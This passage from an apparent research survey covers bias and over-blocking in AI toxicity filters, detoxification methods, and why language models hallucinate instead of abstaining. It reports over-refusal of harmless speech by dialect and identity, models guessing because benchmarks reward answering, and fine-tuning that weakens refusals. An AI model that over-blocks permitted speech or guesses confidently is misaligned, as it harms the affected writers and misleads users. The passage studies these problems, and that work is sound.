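Wrongly blocked replies are concentrated in certain kinds of speech, but the calculation treats every acceptable reply as equally likely to be blocked. Counter-speech, which challenges hateful statements, often has to quote them. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly classed 27 of 173 such counter-speech statements as hate speech. Its explanations mentioned that the words were quoted but still treated them as hateful. The errors were spread evenly across the groups that the quoted statements attacked.

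Reclaimed slurs are even harder for filters to classify. Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems, four general-purpose language models and Perspective on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. Agreement with the majority of annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the systems' instructions. All the systems did worst on the slur reclaimed within Black communities.

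WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. This is partly because the test was a poor fit. AllenAI designed WildGuard to judge requests to chatbots, so Chance and Chang had to read each "harmful" verdict as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. The annotators also had an advantage, because their instructions were to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a post by itself may not reveal. A filter that receives only the text can't recover that information, however good its model is. WildGuard's results were nearly perfect in the *Harmful Intent* tests, even against harmless prompts that looked harmful, so strong results on chatbot requests are weak evidence of how a filter will treat reclaimed language.

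Researchers recognised the problem with dialect years before language models became common filters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the main findings. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers can wrongly treat identity words as signs of toxicity if those words appear too often in abusive training examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. That same year, Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

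The labels were partly at fault. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive. This is the measurement bias that Suresh and Guttag describe, so adding more tweets labeled the same way would not remove it.

When a filter blocks text above a set toxicity score, biased scores lead to unequal blocking. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English. Suppose a harmless message scores 0.3 in standard American English and 0.54 in African American English. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block only the African American English version.

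A higher threshold would let both messages through, but it does not reliably make a filter fairer overall. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) compared four commercial moderation services and found the largest differences in treatment between sexual orientations. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 could improve or worsen fairness. Their main measure compares how often a service flags comments about each group. A filter that flags comments at random would score very well on this measure, so equal flagging is poor evidence that a filter works.

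### Do filters react to identity or to wording?

In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues published an audit that tested seven systems on sentences from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Four were filters that developers use to remove text from training data: two word lists and two classifiers. The other three were guardrails for finished products: Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came out of academic research. All three guardrails flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often than sentences that mentioned cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than sentences about men. One of the word lists, which contains sexual vocabulary, did the same.

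| Sentences mentioning | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard | List of sexual words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% | 48.5% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% | 47.3% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 61.4% |
| Central Americans | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

These rates are high partly because they come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four training-data filters had already flagged. Among 257,210 sentences that none of those filters had flagged, each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%. The table is therefore useful for comparing groups, but it does not show how often a guardrail would block ordinary text about them.

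Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the training-data filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes an African-American drag queen in a film, a character apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera.

The 91.3% is not an error rate for toxicity filters in normal use. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, which probably made the systems look worse. The students judged whether a text should be removed, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it, rather than just whether it was toxic. Llama Guard also covers subjects such as privacy and intellectual property, so it can correctly flag a sentence under its own policy even if a reader sees no reason to remove it. The study had only two annotators, who agreed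 on 85% of their judgements, so it is also weak evidence of how people from other backgrounds would decide.

The audit does not control for wording either. The sexual-word list flags a sentence only if it contains a listed word, so nearly all the sentences about Central Americans must have contained one. Those words, rather than the nationality, may have triggered the guardrails. The same doubt applies to the gap between transgender and cisgender people. Either the sentences about transgender people contained more sexual language, or the list includes words that people use to describe them.

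Wang and Song removed this difficulty by changing only the group named in each statement. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published set of tests for hate speech classifiers, and filled each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each template, they took the difference between a model's error for one group and its average error for the other six, then averaged these differences across the templates. They tested four language models in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on acceptable statements) above 95%.

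In the full set of HateCheck tests, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of acceptable statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. On identical templates, most of the differences in false positives between groups disappeared, and the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives for Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

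Hy4 Preview still missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash still missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classed the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. The explanations show that the model stated different standards for different groups, though they may not reveal how it reached its verdicts.

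The two audits are compatible because they measure different things. Stranisci and colleagues show what happens to text that people actually write, in which different groups appear in different contexts. Wang and Song show what happens when the context is held constant. A transgender writer whose post is blocked for its vocabulary still loses the post, even if the filter would have blocked anyone else for the same words. But the remedy depends on the cause. Developers need to stop the filter from associating the identity word with toxicity if it reacts to that word, and to improve how it handles context if it reacts to the surrounding vocabulary.

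Wang and Song's test contains only 96 acceptable templates, compared with 325 hateful ones, so it could miss small differences in over-blocking. Its short artificial sentences lack the ambiguity of real posts. Chinese companies developed all four models tested. The test does not show that Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard would treat groups equally given the same wording.

### Writing exceptions into the policy

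Wang and Song tried to correct the models by giving them HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess misses for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition also made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants, a group the definition does not mention. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and Hy4 wrote in its explanations that immigrants were not on the list.

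Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which improved four systems but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its F1 score for identifying reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64 out of 1, but its average violation score fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed ones and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the filter became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed posts may indicate some improvement, but the change also makes the filter more likely to miss real abuse.

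A more elaborate fix sets the order in which the filter applies its rules. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, describe LEDGER, a method that leaves the official policy and the model unchanged but adds a short list of more specific rules. Suppose one rule prohibits attacks on religious groups and another permits quoting an attack to criticise it. A post that quotes an attack could match both, and if the list is unordered, it is unclear which rule takes priority. Within each section of the policy, LEDGER checks the exceptions before the violations, and every rule includes the conditions under which it does not apply.

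A second language model writes the rules based on the filter's mistakes on a few hundred labelled examples. LEDGER then counts how many errors each rule corrects and how many correct decisions it overturns. It keeps reliable rules, revises those that cause new errors and removes those that never apply.

On 500 test posts from HateXplain, a social media dataset, LEDGER corrected 79 of the filter's errors and introduced 37 new ones, raising accuracy from 60.2% to 68.6%. Among 137 non-hateful posts that mentioned protected groups, the share wrongly classed as hate speech fell from 40.88% to 16.79%. Some of those posts were offensive in other ways, so a platform might still have had reason to remove them. That share fell from 31% to zero for posts mentioning gay people, but only from 81.8% to 63.6% for posts mentioning Jewish people, of which there were just 11.

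On another collection, Social Bias Frames, the same rate rose from 7.41% to 18.52%, although overall accuracy improved from 73.1% to 80%. The rise was only three more errors among 27 posts, so it could be chance, but a likely reason is that LEDGER wrote more rules for detecting violations than for exceptions, because the original filter had mostly missed hate in this collection. LEDGER was also set to penalize a set of rules only if it raised false positives for protected groups by more than ten percentage points. A company that uses such a method has to decide how much over-blocking it will accept to catch more abuse. The rules also add about 550 to 700 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, to every check, though the system can store and reuse that part of the prompt to reduce computation.

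## Training changes and toxicity

Changing a model's training can make it less likely to write abuse, which leaves less for an output filter to catch. Developers can remove toxic text before pretraining, rewrite it, or leave it in and train the behaviour away afterwards. Experiments since 2025 suggest that some exposure to toxic text can help, even though a model that has never read abuse should be less able to write it.

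### Removing toxic text

Before pretraining a model, a developer can score every document in the training data with a classifier and delete those above a toxicity threshold. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* tested this in 2021 on C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, using Perspective scores. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, while 0.05 kept only 22%. The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on each version and had it continue thousands of text openings, 25 times each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

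| Remedy | After a toxic opening | After a harmless opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| Training documents above 0.2 removed | 63% | 28% |
| Training documents above 0.05 removed | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter only | 31% | 5% |
| Documents above 0.05 removed, plus output filter | 8% | 1% |

The output filter had the model write up to four continuations and chose one that a separate classifier scored as least toxic or close to harmless. This reduced toxicity more than the strictest removal of toxic training text, and combining the two reduced it most. Strict removal also made the model worse at predicting text in general, to about the level of a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

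Deleting whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They targeted medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token removal, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to cutting the computation to about 1/30.

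Toxicity is harder to address by filtering training data than medical knowledge is. Rathi and Radford could still train their filtered model to refuse medical questions, and they think it did so by distinguishing words it had trained on from words it had not. A model trained on text filtered for toxicity has still seen most of the words that people use in insults. To avoid abuse, it has to recognise when those words are abusive, and filtering removes examples it could learn this from.

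### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to pretraining data. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice.

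Language models are thought to represent concepts as directions in their internal activity. A model has more concepts than separate directions, so a rare concept tends to share its direction with others. If toxic text is rare in the training data, pushing the model away from toxicity may therefore damage something unrelated. In a very small test model, training on more examples of a rare pattern gave that pattern a more distinct direction. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity detected toxic text slightly better when the training data had included 4chan.

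The team then used activation steering. They found the toxicity direction in 30 of the model's attention heads, which pass information between words, and shifted the heads' activity away from that direction while the model generated text. The next table gives average toxicity on two sets of prompts, scored by Perspective from 0 to 100. Prediction error measures damage to the model's general ability, so lower is better.

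| Pretraining data | Later treatment | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
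| Clean | Preference fine-tuning | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference fine-tuning | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same prediction error. Its advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. At an error of about 2.9, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

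The gain stopped when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment, because their figure comes from a small model and a single forum. Without steering or fine-tuning, the 4chan model also produces more abusive text than the clean one.

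### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting keeps the subject of a toxic passage but changes how it is expressed. In *Detoxification for LLM* (April 2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues described a method that uses two language models. They fine-tune a small model on hate speech so that it favours toxic words, then instruct a larger model to rewrite each passage. At each step, the system compares the two models' predictions and lowers the larger model's scores for the words that the small model favours most. The more the models disagree, the more words the system penalises and the larger the penalty.

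The system writes several versions and picks the one with the highest value of λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s, where t is the version's toxicity, s is its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets how much weight low toxicity gets relative to similarity. With λ at 0.5, a version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.85, while one with a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.79.

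Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on rewritten hate speech. For GPT2-XL, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 54% to 18%, while the best rival methods lowered it to 42%. The share fell from 59% to 16% for LLaMA2-7B, from 79% to 16% for OPT-6.7B and from 59% to 13% for Falcon-7B. Toxicity about disability, a subject the rewritten texts did not cover, also fell in GPT2-XL, from 40% to 19%.

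The models' writing became more repetitive. In GPT2-XL's output, the number of different word pairs relative to length fell by about half, though its score on a general knowledge test dropped by only one percentage point. The same classifier, Detoxify, helped choose the rewrites and graded the final models, which could make the method look more effective than it is. But a version without that selection step still reduced the toxic share to 26%, so selection can't explain most of the improvement.

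Other teams have built rewriting into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using Llama 3.1 8B to turn harmful web text into explanations of its risks, producing more than 100 billion tokens. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) converts the most harmful examples into requests followed by refusals. It also scatters a warning label through harmful text, so the model learns to predict the label along with the words.

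### Do the two results conflict?

Shao and colleagues want to stop models from acquiring toxic knowledge, while Li and colleagues want models to learn enough about toxicity to be steered away from it. Their experiments do not contradict each other, because all four models in the rewriting study had been pretrained on ordinary web text, including toxic passages, before the team fine-tuned them. The study shows that fine-tuning on rewritten text makes a model less toxic, but it did not test whether leaving the original text out of pretraining would help.

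The 4chan experiment varied the pretraining data but did not test rewritten 4chan posts. A direct test would pretrain one model on the original posts and another on the rewrites, then give both the same later treatment. The model trained on the rewrites might do well if they kept enough information about what makes the originals abusive. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this idea from a related problem. Adding documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's behaviour more than only removing discussion of badly behaved AI. Many of the added documents showed an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it.

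### What preference fine-tuning changes

Developers who leave toxic text in the data can train against the behaviour with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They collect pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjust the model to make the preferred one relatively more likely. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

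Here x is the prompt, y₊ the preferred continuation and y₋ the rejected one. The model in training assigns probability π, and a frozen copy of the original assigns probability π₀. β sets the weight of the comparison, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the original recruitment assistant gives a polite reply a probability of 0.02 and an insult 0.04. After some training, the polite reply rises to 0.03 and the insult falls to 0.02. The ratios of new to original probability are 1.5 and 0.5, and their logarithms differ by about 1.1. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.640, so training continues in that direction. Comparing the model with its original copy also discourages changes larger than the pairs require.

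*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined how direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes GPT-2 medium internally. Training on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights barely changed, including those that promote toxic words. Small adjustments kept the model's internal activity away from the patterns that trigger those weights. When the researchers reactivated those weights, the toxic behaviour returned. The researchers concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write abuse without removing it.

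Later work corrected part of this explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied four models, including GPT-2 medium. They set selected neurons in each original model to their activity levels after DPO. Changing the 256 neurons most closely associated with toxicity produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, this change lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, whereas DPO lowered it to 0.241. Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts across the whole network, including stronger activity in neurons that work against toxicity. But they also found that the weights hardly changed, which supports the view that the toxic knowledge remains.

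If the knowledge remains, further fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language can undermine a model's safety in others. Even unrelated fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

Removing tokens about a subject before pretraining is harder to reverse than unlearning, which tries to disrupt a finished model's knowledge of the subject. Rathi and Radford found that, in their largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token removal as after unlearning. The advantage may be smaller for toxicity, since a model can relearn insults from words it already knows.

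### Detoxification during generation

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it writes, without changing its weights. Some steering methods make the model less likely to choose words that a second model associates with abuse. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, instead adjust the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, leaving the prompt's words unchanged. Their method, TIDE, makes several slightly altered copies of these numbers, has the model continue each one and scores the results for toxicity. It then moves the numbers in the direction that lowered the scores and repeats the process until a continuation scores below 0.5.

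On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, TIDE reduced the share that produced a toxic continuation from 63.9% to 0.3% in GPT-2 Large. The text became less fluent, and the process took up to nine seconds, against about one second for a rival method. TIDE used the toxicity classifier Perspective both to guide the model and to grade it, so the method could repeat its attempts until the output passed something close to the final test. When Detoxify graded the output instead, TIDE still produced less toxicity than rival methods at similar fluency. The main experiments used models without safety training, so they don't show how much further TIDE would reduce toxicity in a modern chatbot.

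### Transfer to other languages

Most training data for detoxification is in English. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) applied DPO with only English preference pairs and tested the models in 17 languages. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The drop was probably smaller for Llama 3 because its fine-tuning adjusted less than 2% of the weights.

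The transfer seems to work because the same neurons respond to toxic prompts in many languages, so suppressing them in English suppresses them in the other languages too. It worked least well in mGPT for Hindi, Korean and Czech, whose representations in that model may be less closely aligned with those of English. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) likewise found that training on limited data transferred well, especially between languages that the model represents similarly.

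These results cover abusive continuations but not the separate task of refusing harmful requests. Dan and colleagues report that models are more likely to comply with malicious requests in languages with little training data, and they consider the transfer of safety training across languages unreliable overall. A company whose applicants write in Hindi would need to test its assistant in Hindi even if it performed well in English.

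### The cost to minority dialects and topics

Two studies in 2021 found that detoxification made models worse at handling language by and about minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One steering method multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, perplexity on tweets in African American English was about three times that on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised this to almost 400 times.

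Xu and colleagues traced the problem to biased toxicity labels, which also distort output filters. Models trained or steered with those labels learned to avoid the dialect and the identity words along with the abuse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found the same pattern in models trained on data with some documents filtered out. The original model predicted text about actors and actresses equally well, but the models trained on filtered data did worse on text about actresses.

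This side effect may also barely show up in perplexity. The same paper proved that an output filter that accepts at least a share ε of n-token texts can raise the prediction error per token by at most −ln(ε)/n. For a filter that accepts a quarter of 100-token texts, that is 0.014, compared with the model's usual error of about 2.4. The filter could therefore reject every text about actresses with little change in perplexity.

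Newer work suggests the problem persists. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but made vulnerable groups even less represented in the data. In June 2026, Dan and colleagues still listed the suppression of dialect and identity-related speech as an unsolved problem.

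Rewriting could cause a similar loss. Shao and colleagues report that their method removed non-standard spellings, and they judge the rewritten text to be better. But people often write African American English with such spellings, as in "disrespectin", so a rewriter might standardise the dialect as well as remove the abuse. Shao and colleagues do not separate their main results by dialect, so they cannot rule this out.

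### When to train and when to filter

Training is most useful when toxic replies are common. If 5% of a million replies are toxic, the earlier hypothetical filter, which catches 95% of them, lets 2,500 through. If training first reduces the toxic share to 1%, the same filter lets 500 through. But it still blocks about 9,900 acceptable replies, so its precision falls from 83% to 49%.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* observed this effect. Human raters judged most of the continuations with high Perspective scores from strongly detoxified models to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations from the most strictly filtered model. If toxic replies are already rare, further training can remove few of them and may still damage the model's handling of dialects. Sending doubtful replies to a recruiter would then be a better use of effort.

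The choice between a filter and a training change also depends on who controls the weights. The logistics company may be unable to fine-tune its model, and it can't use TIDE without access to the prompt's internal representation, so a filter may be its only option. A developer that publishes its weights has more reason to change the training, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

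When the rules change, a filter with a written policy is easier to update than a trained model, although a company should test the new version before relying on it. Li, Yong and Bach needed up to 12 hours of DPO for their smallest models and about 24 hours for those with 7 or 8 billion weights, not counting the time to prepare the pairs. Changing the pretraining data means pretraining the model again, which takes far longer. A lasting rule, such as never insulting an applicant, can justify a training change, but a filter is better for a slur that people started using last week.

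## Why models guess, and what fine-tuning changes

False statements are harder to train away than abuse because they have several causes. Suppose the recruitment assistant tells an applicant that the logistics company opened in 1987, when it opened in 1994. The answer would look the same whichever cause produced it.

| Cause of the wrong year | What training can do |
|---|---|
| The year never appeared in the training data | Add it, preferably during pretraining |
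| The model learned the year but can't recall it when someone asks in this way | Improve recall after pretraining, or let the model reason before it answers |
| Fine-tuning on other facts disrupted it | Change how the fine-tuning works |
| The model had no good basis for an answer and guessed | Reward abstention |
| The right year was in the prompt and the model misreported it | Make the model follow its sources more closely, though this won't help the system fetch the right document |

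These causes can combine. If the assistant never learned the year, that gap explains why it could not give the right answer, but not why it gave a wrong one instead of replying "I don't know."

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

Missing knowledge explains fewer errors than one might expect. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer, then had it continue the text or answer a question. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers on either task were right. It counted as known if the model met the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two of those questions reversed the fact, and a model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig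 but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. These models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall rate for obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. More pretraining data would therefore do little to fix many of these errors, but better post-training or more time to reason might help.

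A model must pass all four questions to count as knowing a fact, so a user who asks a single question would meet fewer failures than these figures suggest. But developers are likely to include Wikipedia in pretraining, so models have probably stored its facts more often than facts from elsewhere, such as one company's visa policy.

### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining produces false statements even from error-free data. They compare generating a statement with judging whether one is valid. In the judging task, half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The two error rates are then related by

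err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, err_judge is the share of judgements that are wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

This is because each wrong judgement corresponds to a fault in the generator. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a substantial probability and will sometimes generate it. If the judge rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. Probabilities must add up to one, so in a calibrated model the missing share goes mostly to errors. The factor of two appears because errors and valid statements each make up half of the judging task.

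Birthdays show the effect most strongly because they follow no pattern. For someone whose birthday is not in the training data, a judge can do little better than guess at random, so err_judge is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", which makes |V|/|E| tiny. A calibrated model that answers such questions will therefore nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

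The number of facts that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how many are missing from it. If many birthdays appear only once, many more are probably missing, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to find new ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts without a pattern, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears once. If that share is 20%, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The full bound is lower because it subtracts corrections, which shrink as the data grow. For the same 20% share, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

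Other errors come from a poor model rather than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach the model to abstain when it lacks a fact, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstention. The tenth gave partial credit, though its grading might still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who improve their models' scores on such tests also encourage guessing.

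Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers by t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that a model should have before it answers. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0. If a model has probability p of being correct, its expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8/0.2 = 4 points. A model that is 90% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9.

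Some school examinations and specialised hallucination tests already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to do the same, and to state in each question's instructions how confident a model should be before answering. One model can then adapt to different penalties. Without a stated threshold, a model that often abstains could score best under one penalty and a model that usually answers could score best under another.

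### How far the argument goes

The mathematical argument does not prove that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a badly calibrated model of language. The bound applies to calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce, and post-training can change that calibration.

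The argument about grading is plausible but has less direct support. The review shows what benchmarks reward, but it doesn't show that changing them would change the models. A model could also learn to abstain when a prompt states a penalty but still guess in ordinary conversations, where nobody states one.

There is evidence that models guess even when their own scores give some indication that they should abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with text that lacked the necessary information. For each question, they took the model's highest score for a token that begins an answer and subtracted its highest score for a token that begins an abstention. This margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every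 test. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a range from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

Some components in the network's earlier layers favoured answering, and some in later layers favoured abstaining, but too weakly to reverse the outcome. A small classifier that read the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own margin. It also reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. This supports the view that guessing is partly a behaviour that training could change. But it may be easier to detect that a text lacks an answer than to detect that a model has not memorised an obscure birthday. A company would also need access to the model's internal activity to use this classifier.

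The proposed penalty suits some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as coding. SWE-bench, one of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues want to change, already tests the code a model writes. A programmer who can also run such tests may prefer one success in five attempts to five abstentions.

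A single threshold also treats all errors alike. An applicant could lose a job over a wrong answer about visas, while the wrong founding year would hardly matter to her. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and its users. They also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leave out other useful responses, such as giving a less precise answer or asking what the user meant.

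### Training a model to abstain

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether rewards could teach two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, to abstain. The team trained them on questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The team varied the reward for abstaining, r.

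The rewards imply a confidence threshold. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This beats the reward for abstaining, r, when p is above (1 + r)/2. With r at 0.3, a model should answer only if it is more than 65% sure. With r at −0.5, the threshold is 25%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly among four options.

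| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no abstention option | None | 46.8% / 53.2% / – | 67.5% / 32.5% / – |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
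| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

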